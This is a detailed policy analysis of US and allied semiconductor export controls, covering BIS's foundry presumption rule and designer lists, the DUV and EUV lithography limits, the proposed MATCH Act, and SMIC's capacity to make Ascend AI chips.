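Foundries and packagers had to comply with the new rule from 31 January 2025. It applies to "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits", which BIS defines as logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors. The definition does not mention AI, so it also covers the processor in a phone or a network switch if a foundry made it in one of these ways.

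A foundry or OSAT that wants to ship such a chip must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter tier, and that the designer intends it for data centres. The law firm ArentFox Schiff points out that the second presumption matters because there are exemptions for chips with other uses. Without it, a customer could describe a server chip as a gaming chip and the foundry could accept the description.

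Under the rule, a foundry must presume that a chip is restricted until it has evidence of a kind BIS accepts. Previously, it could ship an order unless it had reason for suspicion. The presumption applies only to foundries and OSATs, not to a company that exports finished phones, for example. It also does not cover items under 4A090 or the similar entries for computers. BIS expected the rule to matter mainly when a foundry sends chips to a designer or a packager.

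In January 2025 the presumption had worldwide effect, because the AI Diffusion Rule, released two days earlier, required a licence for 3A090.a chips in every country. BIS also narrowed two exceptions to that requirement. One, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, lets companies ship restricted chips to private firms outside Macau and the D:5 countries for development, production or storage. After the change, a 3A090.a chip qualified for this exception only if BIS recognised its designer as approved or authorised.

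### Three ways to overcome it

A foundry or OSAT can overcome the presumption with any one of three kinds of evidence:

1. **A statement from a recognised designer.** If BIS has approved the designer, or the designer counts as authorised, its datasheet is enough, provided that the TPP and performance density on it put the chip outside 3A090.a.
2. **The foundry's own transistor count.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
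3. **An approved OSAT's transistor count.** A packager on BIS's list does the work and attests to the same thing.

BIS states that a foundry cannot rely on the word of the end user or anyone else in the transaction.

The foundry estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit on a square millimetre, then adding up the dies in the package. The total includes only logic dies made at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, so it excludes memory and older silicon. This method usually gives too high a figure because few designs fill a die completely. In a close case the foundry may use design software to estimate the transistors actually on the die.

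For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for shipments completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. BIS did not say which figure applies in 2028, although 35 billion is the natural reading. Ordinary processors tend to gain transistors with each generation, so a fixed limit would cover more of them every year. The limit stays at 30 billion for packages with HBM, which are more likely to be AI chips.

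BIS argued that a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip, but one with 29 billion transistors and the H100's performance per transistor would have a TPP of about 5,700, well over the limit of 4,800. The attestation removes only the presumption, so such a chip remains restricted, and a foundry that knows its real performance must still get a licence. But a foundry that does not know could ship it after counting the transistors correctly. Large dies like those in the Ascend 910B would not pass. At roughly 90 million transistors per square millimetre, about what TSMC's 7-nanometre process can fit, any die larger than about 330 square millimetres has more than 30 billion transistors. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres.

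### Approved and authorised designers

The quickest route for a large company is to be on the list of approved designers. BIS began with 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and Tesla, and some foreign companies such as MediaTek of Taiwan, Infineon of Germany and Sony of Japan. The government considered each company's record of complying with export controls, its history of buying advanced chips and its ability to prevent diversion. Other designers can apply. They must describe their ownership and any links with governments or armed forces, list the chips they plan to make and agree to inspections by American officials. A refusal does not create a new licence requirement for the applicant.

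BIS chose 24 approved OSATs in a similar way, including ASE, Amkor, Samsung and TSMC. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country cannot join either list, because BIS thought they might come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

Authorised status was meant for the many designers that BIS had not yet vetted. A designer qualified if it met these conditions:

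- It had its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5, which contain mostly American allies and members of international export-control arrangements.
- It was not located in Macau or a D:5 country and did not have its ultimate parent there.
- It agreed to give the foundry the information that BIS wanted.

At first the government did not have to check designers in advance. BIS relied on foundries, which must report every quarter on the chips they make for authorised designers if those chips fall, or are presumed to fall, under 3A090.a. Each report names the designer, the products and the quantities sold, and includes a form with 21 questions about the customer. The foundry must say, for example, whether the customer lacks a website, shares managers with a listed organisation, is ordering more than a firm of its size should need, or is paying above the market price. A "yes"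 that the foundry cannot explain is a red flag. Foundries do not have to report on approved designers.

### An example: two dies in one package

Suppose a customer orders a 250-square-millimetre die on a process that can fit 100 million transistors per square millimetre, so the foundry counts it as 25 billion transistors. The die's TPP is 1,500, so on its own it falls outside 3A090. The customer then has another company put two of the dies in one package, which has a TPP of 3,000 on 500 square millimetres of silicon. Its performance density is 6.0, just above the limit of 5.92, which puts it in 3A090.a. Red Flag 19 would not have applied even to the finished package, because the flag required more than 50 billion transistors and the package has exactly 50 billion.

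Under the January 2025 rule, what the foundry could do depended on the designer and the packager.

| Designer | Packager | One die per package | Two dies per package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Any | Datasheet overcomes the presumption | Datasheet shows that the chip is restricted |
| Authorised | Any | Datasheet overcomes the presumption; foundry reports the sale | Datasheet shows that the chip is restricted; foundry reports the sale |
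| Neither | Foundry or approved OSAT | Count of 25 billion overcomes the presumption | Count of 50 billion is too high, so the foundry must treat the chip as restricted |
| Neither | Anyone else | Nobody can supply a valid count, so the foundry must treat the chip as restricted | Same |

The table assumes that designers tell the truth. If an approved designer gave the foundry a datasheet for one die while planning to package two, the foundry could ship the dies without further checks. BIS accepts that risk because it has examined these companies, and they would lose a valuable status if it caught them lying. An authorised designer could do the same, but BIS would learn its name and the number of chips within about four months. An unknown designer gains nothing by lying about performance, because the foundry is not allowed to use its datasheet. It would have to deceive the packager or find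 one willing to report a false count.

Sophgo could not have become an authorised designer because it is a Chinese company. A shell company in Taiwan or Japan with a hidden Chinese owner might have become one, at least until the foundry's questions or BIS's checks exposed the owner.

### What BIS has changed since

BIS meant the lighter checks on authorised designers to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, designers would have had to apply for approval to count as authorised, and their status would have ended 180 days after they applied. A week before that deadline, BIS moved it to 31 December 2026, giving designers more time to apply and itself more time to process applications. In *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), BIS estimates that the extension will bring in 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

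The extension spared companies whose applications BIS might not have decided in time, but it also kept the less secure arrangement in place for another eight months. The 180-day clock also gives companies an odd incentive to apply late. A company that applies on 31 December 2026 keeps its authorised status until late June 2027. On the wording of the rule, one that applied at the start of July 2026 would have used up its 180 days before the new requirement began, and would be worse off than the late applicant unless BIS had approved it by then.

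A larger change came in May 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement that the foundry rule relied on. The older headquarters condition stayed in force, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains, and so did the 2023 list of countries. But neither covered, for example, a designer in Singapore with no known Chinese parent. A foundry might have had to presume that such a customer's chip was restricted and still have needed no licence to ship it there. That seems to have left a gap in countries without a country-specific licence requirement, where an intermediary would be most useful.

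The November 2026 rule on rented computing closed this gap. It took effect on 19 November and requires foundries and OSATs to get a licence to ship 3A090.a chips to any destination if the chips' designer is neither approved nor authorised. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS also removed the two transistor-count routes for designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 or one of five newly controlled countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). These designers generally have to be approved or authorised before a foundry can overcome the presumption.

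In the example above, a Singaporean designer that is not approved could no longer get even the single-die package based on transistor count. The company cannot become authorised either, because Singapore is outside groups A:1 and A:5.

For Chinese designers, the change appears to affect far more than AI chips. They cannot become approved or authorised designers, and they can no longer use the transistor-count routes. If the summary in National Law Review is complete, a foundry must presume that any Chinese-designed logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below is an AI chip for data centres, even if it is a small phone processor with 15 billion transistors. The foundry would then have to apply for a licence to deliver the chip, which BIS could still grant for ordinary products.

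BIS also broadly interpreted an existing control on chips made or shipped "for an entity" with its headquarters or parent in Macau or a D:5 country. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now says the phrase has always covered direct or indirect purchases by such a company, even if the goods went to someone else. That would include a foundry order an intermediary places for a Chinese company. BIS advised companies that had broken the control because they read it more narrowly to report themselves.

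### Israeli designers and other complaints

Sorting designers by country puts Israeli companies at a disadvantage. The headquarters rule keeps them out of authorised status because Israel is in neither group A:1 nor A:5. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for Israeli advanced-chip designers that BIS has not already approved. Israel is also in group D:4, so its designers seem to lose the transistor-count routes as well. Yet BIS exempted Israel from the 2023 licence requirement for chip exports because it belongs to group A:6. Israeli customers could therefore buy Nvidia's AI chips without a licence, while an Israeli start-up needed the American government's approval to have its own chips made in Taiwan. The start-up can apply to become an approved designer, but the November rule gives it no interim status while its application is pending.

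A foreign designer might also object that the list favours established companies. Most of the 33 original names are American, and the selection criteria include a long history of buying advanced chips, which start-ups lack. But BIS also accepts applicants with credible plans to design chips. It noted that designers in the countries eligible for authorised status account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so most trade could continue without licences.

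BIS's estimates of the paperwork are hard to believe. It expected the January 2025 rule to produce 1,704 extra submissions a year that would take 385 hours in all, or less than 14 minutes each. Answering the 21 questions on the customer form carefully would take longer. BIS argues that few foundries can make these chips, so a small number of companies with expert staff do the reporting for a much larger number of designers. That arrangement is sensible, but it still leaves those companies with a lot of work. Holland & Knight describe the November 2026 changes as a significant new burden on designers, foundries, cloud providers and others.

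A drafting error in the January 2025 rule has added to the difficulty. Under one paragraph as printed, foundries must presume that a chip is restricted when its package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS's explanation makes clear that it meant the opposite. A careful lawyer can work out the intended meaning, but the rule was supposed to give foundries clear criteria.

The most strategically important complaint concerns Chinese designers of ordinary chips. If TSMC has to seek a licence for every modern phone or car processor they order, some will turn to SMIC. Opponents of the controls would say this again hands customers to a Chinese manufacturer. It might not help Huawei's AI business in the short run, because the orders would compete with Ascend dies for SMIC's advanced production lines. Over several years, though, the extra revenue and experience could help SMIC add capacity. Supporters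 can reply that BIS tried the narrower approach first, and that a company willing to disguise an AI chip can pass it off as a phone chip.

### What would show that the gap is closed

The foundry rule probably stops a repeat of the Sophgo order in its original form. If a Chinese designer asked TSMC for millions of large dies, the dies would exceed the transistor limit, and a datasheet describing a harmless chip would make no difference. BIS has not shown publicly that the rule stops less obvious attempts. Its decision to tighten the rule again in November 2026 suggests that it still saw a risk from designers outside the main allied countries, though the decision is not evidence that any particular chips got through.

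Finding more TSMC dies in Huawei processors would not by itself show a new leak, because Huawei may have been using up stock that it built before the rule. A processor sold in 2026 could contain a die that TSMC made in 2023. A die made on a TSMC process that Huawei had not used before, or with a design that did not exist before 2025, would be strong evidence of a new leak. If laboratories such as TechInsights keep finding that new Ascend designs come only from SMIC, the gap has probably closed for Huawei. Those findings would be weaker evidence about smaller Chinese designers, because fewer people take their products apart.

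The foundries' quarterly reports could provide better evidence, because they record how many chips each authorised designer received. BIS could compare those quantities with the designer's sales of finished products. If a small company received a million dies and sold 50,000 processors, the other dies would be unaccounted for. The reports are not public, but BIS could publish, without naming customers, how many designers applied, how many it refused, and how many orders foundries turned down after the customer checks. It could also send inspectors to count the dies at a sample of packagers. Without such figures, outsiders will learn of a failure much as they did in 2024, from someone taking a processor apart after millions of dies had already reached their buyer.

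## Whether China can be kept from the machines that make advanced chips

If foreign foundries turn Chinese designers away, those designers need Chinese factories, which still depend on foreign machines. The denial camp and many supporters of conditional sales agree that the best of these machines should stay out of China. Lithography machines are the hardest to replace, because ASML makes every EUV machine and most of the advanced DUV ones.

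### Why EUV prints in one exposure what DUV needs several for

In DUV lithography, a machine shines laser light through a mask that carries the pattern of one layer, and a lens shrinks the image onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive film. A chemical bath washes away part of the film, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the material underneath. A formula gives the finest lines that one exposure can print:

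**half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture**

The half-pitch is half the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ stands for everything else, such as the mask, the film and the angle of the light. It cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure, and good factories reach about 0.27.

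The most advanced DUV machines use 193-nanometre light and immersion lithography, in which a film of water between the lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. With k₁ at 0.27, the half-pitch is about 39 nanometres, so lines printed in one exposure must be at least about 77 nanometres apart, centre to centre. A standard EUV machine uses 13.5-nanometre light. Its numerical aperture is only 0.33, but even with a looser k₁ of 0.32 the half-pitch is 13 nanometres, so lines can be 26 nanometres apart.

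Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine operates in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. It makes the light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of tin droplets a second. Two German companies supply these parts, with Zeiss making the mirrors and Trumpf the laser.

The tightest wires in TSMC's 7-nanometre chips are 40 nanometres apart. EUV can print them in one exposure. With DUV, a factory can print every second wire, 80 nanometres apart, etch those, and then print the remaining wires in the gaps. It can also print a set of lines once, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the original lines, which leaves two lines for each one printed. Repeating this gives four, but the factory then needs further exposures to cut the lines where they should end. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips with DUV alone, so these methods work, but they are slower and less accurate than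 a single EUV exposure and produce fewer usable chips.

A modern immersion machine exposes about 275 wafers an hour. If a layer needs four exposures, the machine finishes fewer than 70 wafers an hour, not counting the extra etching and coating. An EUV machine that finishes the same layer in one exposure, at 160 wafers an hour, therefore replaces more than two immersion machines.

Each exposure must also line up with the one before it, and engineers call any misalignment overlay. If the wires and the gaps between them are 20 nanometres wide, a shift of 3 nanometres leaves a gap of 17 on one side and 23 on the other. A slightly larger shift can cause a short circuit. Extra steps also lower the yield, the share of dies that work. If, for illustration, a DUV process needs 30 more steps than an EUV one and each spoils 2.3% of the dies, the extra steps halve the yield.

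Unnamed industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made this way at about 40%, compared with a usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The figure is plausible. David Dai of the broker Bernstein says in the same article that Chinese chipmakers are "not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have.

Immersion machines are hard to regulate because the same machine can make both ordinary and advanced chips. The wires in a 28-nanometre chip, the kind used in cars and household electronics, are about 90 nanometres apart, so the machine can print them in one exposure. It can print a 7-nanometre chip by using several exposures, which must be accurately aligned. Overlay, the measure of that alignment, is therefore the best available dividing line, and both American and Dutch rules use it.

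### How the Netherlands came to withhold EUV

Washington relied on the Dutch government to keep EUV machines out of China, because they contained too little American content to fall under the EAR. ASML had an order from a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC, and had obtained a Dutch export licence. In 2019 the Dutch government blocked the sale at the last minute under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

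amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece in a newsletter sympathetic to Trump, adds that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo took the matter to Prime Minister Mark Rutte and that American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The Dutch let the licence lapse, and ASML never shipped the machine. The newsletter cites the case as proof that pressure works without legislation, but the Dutch were giving up one sale to one customer. Today ASML would be giving up a large share of its business.

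The ban has held for seven years, but China is still trying to build its own machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

### The American rules on tools

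After 2019, Chinese factories that could not get EUV machines bought DUV machines, and the United States began to control other things an advanced factory needs. The October 2022 rules did this in three ways, one of which was a new entry on the BIS control list, 3B090. It covered equipment that BIS considered essential to advanced chips, mostly machines that deposit thin layers of metal. Selling this equipment to China required a licence.

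Second, BIS restricted sales to particular factories. An exporter needed a licence to send any item under the EAR, even a common tool or spare part, to a Chinese factory if the exporter knew that the factory made "advanced-node" chips. These were:

- logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors;
- NAND flash memory, which stores data without power, with 128 layers or more;
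- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less.

Third, BIS required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before supporting the development or production of such chips in China, even if the goods involved were foreign. American toolmakers soon pulled their engineers out of advanced Chinese factories, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. A year later, BIS exempted Americans working for companies with headquarters in allied countries, so ASML's American staff could serve Chinese customers again.

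The factory test depends on what the seller knows, a weakness BIS later found in its foundry rules also. A Chinese company may run both a 28-nanometre and a 7-nanometre plant, and the supplier may have only the customer's word for which one will receive the machine. Suppliers asked BIS to publish the names of the factories. BIS agreed in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that naming them would make the controls more effective.

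In October 2023 BIS widened the list of equipment, moved the 3B090 tools into two older entries, 3B001 and 3B002, and required licences for exports to Macau and every D:5 country. The Dutch controlled immersion lithography machines with an overlay error of up to 1.5 nanometres, measured on a single machine. BIS also controlled machines with errors of up to 2.4 nanometres if they were going to advanced factories. To reach Dutch machines with few American parts, it removed the minimum share of American content for these additional machines, so a single American component was enough to bring one under the EAR unless the exporting country controlled the machine itself.

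By December 2024 BIS had found that Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign tools made with American technology, or containing chips that could not have been made without it. It added two foreign direct product rules. One covers certain advanced tools bound for Macau or any D:5 country. The other covers a much wider range of tools and parts, but only for organisations marked "footnote 5" on the Entity List, a new label BIS gave to companies it linked to advanced chipmaking.

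Both rules can apply to a tool merely because it contains a chip. BIS reasoned that American machines are so common in chip factories that a supplier should presume any chip came from a factory using at least one. Nearly every modern chipmaking tool contains chips, so this presumption brings almost the whole industry within the rules' reach.

Alongside its HBM controls, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, more than 100 of them toolmakers. BIS had previously tried to keep machines from factories, and with these listings it also tried to keep foreign parts from the Chinese firms that might replace ASML or Applied Materials.

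BIS then exempted the countries that mattered most. The two new rules generally do not apply to tools that companies ship from certain allied countries, which include the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. BIS said it exempted these countries because their governments belong to international export-control arrangements and have the authority to control these tools themselves. The exemption does not cover companies with a Chinese parent.

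The rule also left out machines that had already arrived in China. If a supplier had shipped a machine to a Chinese warehouse for a particular factory, moving it to that factory did not count as a new transfer and needed no licence under the new provisions. Chinese buyers who had stocked up early could therefore install their machines later.

BIS has changed the tool rules little since then. In 2026 the Commerce Department instead sent suppliers letters about Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, which is best known for older chips. Like the 2024 letter to TSMC, these letters bind only their recipients, so a competitor that didn't receive one can fill the order if no other control applies. But the department can issue them quickly, and they leave no dispute about what the supplier knew.

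### Dutch and Japanese rules, and foreign factories in China

The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own controls in 2023, after months of talks with Washington. In July, Japan began requiring export licences for another 23 kinds of equipment, covering cleaning, deposition, etching, lithography and inspection. In September, the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion machines, and for certain deposition tools. Neither country's rules name China.

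Shipments under existing licences continued for the rest of that year. On 1 January 2024 ASML disclosed that the Dutch government had withdrawn part of a licence for two of its newer immersion models. That September the Netherlands brought two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, under its own licensing, and Washington, which had been controlling them, returned control to the Dutch government. The amuse on X newsletter presents this as a success for the American method, in which Washington acts first and lets an ally take over once the ally's rules match its own.

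American, Dutch and Japanese rules still differ on maintenance. American companies such as Lam Research and KLA may not service tools at advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The Dutch and Japanese governments allow this even for machines they would no longer let the companies sell.

BIS made separate arrangements for foreign companies' factories in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian, and TSMC makes logic chips in Nanjing. A strict factory test would have stopped tools reaching these factories too. BIS gave the companies temporary permission in October 2022, and later approved them as "validated end-users", which let them receive American tools without applying each time. In 2025 it withdrew that status, effective at the end of the year,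 and then gave them annual licences for 2026. BIS said it would license what the factories needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade.

Annual licences let BIS check what these factories import, but the companies now have to plan for equipment that lasts decades with permission for only 12 months at a time. The licences also create a risk of diversion, since an approved factory's spare parts could reach a Chinese-owned one. No published evidence shows that this has happened on a large scale.

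### What China bought before the rules tightened

Chinese companies used gaps between the rules to buy machines. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times. The share then fell. China made up 29.1% of ASML's total net sales in 2025, and the company expects about 20% in 2026, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). The often-quoted figure of a third for 2025 appears to count only machines and not servicing.

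Some of that buying was stockpiling by companies that bought machines early because they feared losing access. Some was ordinary expansion, since Chinese foundries were building many plants for older chips. China's share of sales also rises when customers elsewhere cut their orders. The sales figures don't show how much each cause contributed, but the number of machines matters more than why they were bought, because machines bought for older chips can also print advanced ones.

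Published counts of the machines in China vary widely. IO+ reports more than 300 DUV machines running in Chinese factories, and Hindustan Times cites an estimate of at least 340, more than double the number at the end of 2023. ASML's head in China put the company's total there at nearly 1,400 at the end of 2023.

The 1,400 figure includes inspection tools and every kind of lithography machine, even old ones that print coarse layers. The lower counts almost certainly cover only immersion machines, and spending figures support this. IO+ reports that Chinese manufacturers spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. If their stock grew by about 170 machines, they paid about $76 million for each, which is roughly the price of an immersion machine and several times the price of an older one.

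A count can also vary with its date, because the stock of immersion machines doubled in under three years. It can vary with whether it includes machines in warehouses and the machines in China that belong to Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. For estimating how many AI chips China could make, the useful number is immersion machines in Chinese-owned factories, running or in storage, and nobody has published a reliable one.

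### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the House and Senate in April 2026. The bill sets a deadline for talks with allies, after which Washington must impose its own limits on suppliers in countries that have not adopted matching ones. Some of the bill's controls cover particular machines for any buyer in China, and others cover anything that goes to particular factories.

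Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes a bill whose new countrywide ban would apply to immersion DUV machines. The original bill also covered cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes in memory chips at very low temperatures, but an amendment removed them. The bill would also write existing countrywide controls on other tools into law.

The Senate and House began with different texts. The table compares the Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), as introduced, with the House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the rewritten version that went before the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

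| Term | Senate bill as introduced | House committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Policy on sales licences | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at advanced factories | Licence required, policy of denial | Licence required |
| Existing foreign-owned factories in China | Exempt from the countrywide ban | Exempt from the countrywide ban |
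| Expiry | None | After five years |

The House text is ambiguous on servicing. Its main provisions require only a licence, but a reporting clause has officials certify that they review servicing applications under "the same standard". That phrase comes just after a clause on presumption of denial for sales. It could mean that BIS must presume denial for servicing too, or only that American and allied officials should apply the same test.

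The substitute defines servicing broadly, to include installing, calibrating and repairing a machine, updating its software, diagnosing faults remotely and training the customer's staff. It also treats any Chinese company that makes chipmaking equipment as a restricted factory, so a foreign supplier could not sell it parts such as light sources or optics.

The versions also identify the restricted companies differently. The Senate bill lists SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC in its findings. The House substitute refers to a 2022 law that covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, and relies on the advanced-node test for other companies. A Hua Hong plant that makes only older chips might therefore fall outside the factory controls in the House version, though it still could not buy a new immersion machine.

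The committee approved an amended version of the substitute by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April 2026, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. In July, senators planned to include the act in a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks' website. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed sources, that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to put the act in the final defence bill.

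Congress had not yet passed the defence bill or released its final text. According to Eastland's sources, negotiators had softened the rule on servicing, so that toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban. Hindustan Times reported that allies would have eight months, which matches the House's 240 days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act is likely to become law unless negotiators remove it from the bill.

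### The dispute with the allies

Supporters of the act argue that American limits are pointless while other countries sell and service comparable machines. In Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who criticised the Megaspeed listing, called the act "critical to protecting U.S. and allied dominance in advanced chipmaking". The article also reports that lawmakers worry Chinese companies buy equipment for older factories and later move it to advanced ones. A countrywide ban avoids this problem because the seller no longer has to guess which factory will use the machine.

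American toolmakers also have a commercial reason to want common rules, because they already face the strictest limits and foreign competitors can take the business they lose. The House text says that nothing in it directs officials to adopt controls on American companies that allied countries do not match.

Opponents object most strongly to the effect on ordinary chips. Hindustan Times notes that China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips and could not expand that production without new DUV machines. It expects supplies of these chips and of older memory chips to tighten. Supporters have no technical answer, because the same machines make both ordinary and advanced chips. They can only argue that the shortage is worth accepting, or that factories elsewhere will expand, which takes years.

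Opponents also repeat ASML's argument that restrictions push China to build its own tools. Bernstein estimates, as reported in Hindustan Times, that the share of Chinese tool purchases going to Chinese suppliers rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. This growth began before most of the tool controls and continued under them, so it supports the argument only weakly.

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push the company out of the market, according to IO+. On that view, ASML will lose its Chinese customers whatever Washington does. China's share of ASML's sales has already halved since 2024 without any new law, so the revenue at stake is smaller than it was, though still substantial. IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion of sales is at risk, compared with $1 billion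 to $1.5 billion for servicing alone.

Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the US chip bill extremely reckless and unnecessary because rules and agreements already exist, according to UA.News' *Прем'єр Нідерландів назвав законопроєкт США про чипи вкрай необачним*, a Ukrainian summary of a Politico report. The European Commission also opposes the bill. The Dutch government objects to American jurisdiction and also has to consider that China may retaliate.

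Some of the act's opponents in Washington share its goal. The amuse on X newsletter argues that the president already has the power to press the allies, and that a fixed list of demands would stop him from trading concessions. Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The newsletter says Congress would be telling the Dutch in advance which offers Trump can accept. This is a fair description of the House text, which forbids officials to use the extension to accept allied rules with a weaker effect. But a deadline can help a negotiator, because an ally that expects the president to relent has little reason to concede. Dutch policy has been tightest after specific American pressure, in 2019 and again in 2023.

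Chinese buyers would know that sales may end in eight months and would have a strong reason to order now, a risk noted in both versions of the bill. If China's stock of immersion machines has been growing by about 60 a year, it would grow by about 40 in 240 days, or about 50 if the deadline were extended to 300 days. That would increase a stock of 340 by 12% to 15% before the ban begins, and a rush of orders could add more. The House version makes any extension conditional on steps to prevent stockpiling, but sets no such condition for the first 240 days.

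### Servicing or new sales

A factory's output of advanced chips depends on how many machines it has, how much of the time they run, how many exposures each wafer needs, and the yield. A ban on sales stops the number of machines from growing. A ban on servicing reduces running time and probably also yield, because the alignment between chip layers drifts as parts wear. Which ban limits China more depends on how quickly unserviced machines deteriorate.

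If China would otherwise buy 60 new machines a year, a sales ban would leave it with 340 machines after one year instead of 400, or 15% fewer. After two years it would have 26% fewer. To limit China more than a sales ban, a servicing ban would therefore have to cut the output of the existing machines by more than 15% in its first year and by more than 26% by the end of the second. These figures ignore the few comparable machines that Chinese companies can buy at home.

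Limits on sales and servicing overlap in practice. Under the House definition, ASML would need a licence to install a new machine, so a full servicing ban would stop most new machines from working. A sales ban would leave existing machines running. A full servicing ban should therefore be at least as strong as a sales ban, unless Chinese engineers can install and maintain the machines themselves.

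Export controls have some chance of keeping China from these machines. Lithos Graphein, the pseudonym of a lithography specialist quoted by Hindustan Times, expects that if ASML could not service its machines, the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company. It could hire ASML's local staff, take machines apart and use their data. Stripping one machine for parts can keep others running for a while, but a company does not learn to make Zeiss's optics that way. The greater risk is that China would gain knowledge rather than parts, because a servicing ban would release trained engineers who now work for ASML.

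American toolmakers stopped servicing advanced Chinese factories in October 2022, but SMIC has since made 7-nanometre processors for Huawei. However, ASML and Tokyo Electron kept working in China, and American companies mostly make etching, deposition and inspection tools, which Chinese suppliers can replace more easily than ASML's lithography machines. SMIC's production therefore gives little reason to think that Chinese factories would cope equally well without ASML.

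The machines' service records would provide better evidence. ASML knows how often its machines in China need servicing, how long they run between faults, and how their overlay changes after a missed service. It also knows which parts wear out first, and customs data could show whether Chinese factories have stockpiled them. If most machines stay accurate for two years using parts already in China, a servicing ban would work too slowly, and Washington and The Hague should concentrate on restricting sales. If overlay drifts out of tolerance within months, requiring licences for servicing is the stronger tool, and governments could apply the requirement only to advanced factories to avoid disrupting the production of ordinary chips.

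If the act passes with the softened terms, BIS will have to decide which of these applications to approve. It could measure the effect of refusals directly by publishing how many it refuses and comparing the output of factories that lose ASML's engineers with that of factories that keep them. A Chinese company that expects to lose servicing at its 7-nanometre plant could spoil the comparison by moving in freshly serviced machines from a 28-nanometre plant, so inspectors would need to track machines by serial number.

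## How many AI chips China can make for itself

Chinese factories already make AI processors with the immersion lithography machines they have. Huawei designs most of these processors, under the name Ascend, and SMIC makes a growing share of the dies. Annual output depends on SMIC's process, how many dies work, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese companies have found harder to make than processors.

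### What SMIC does without EUV

SMIC was making 7-nanometre-class chips before BIS issued its first rules in October 2022. TechInsights had identified one in a Bitcoin mining machine that July. In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, and SMIC made the phone's 7-nanometre-class processor in far larger numbers than the mining chip.

SMIC has since moved to its N+3 process, which it uses for Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. Some reports call N+3 a 5-nanometre process, but Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, puts it in the 7-nanometre class and reports that a teardown showed denser circuits but a large remaining gap in energy efficiency. According to Epoch AI, an American research institute that tracks computing for AI, N+3 fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. TSMC's first 5-nanometre process, in production since 2020,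 fits about 138 million, and the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million, about twice as many as N+3.

Making these chips with repeated DUV exposures is slow. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged Ascend, while TSMC takes about three months for chips at similar nodes.

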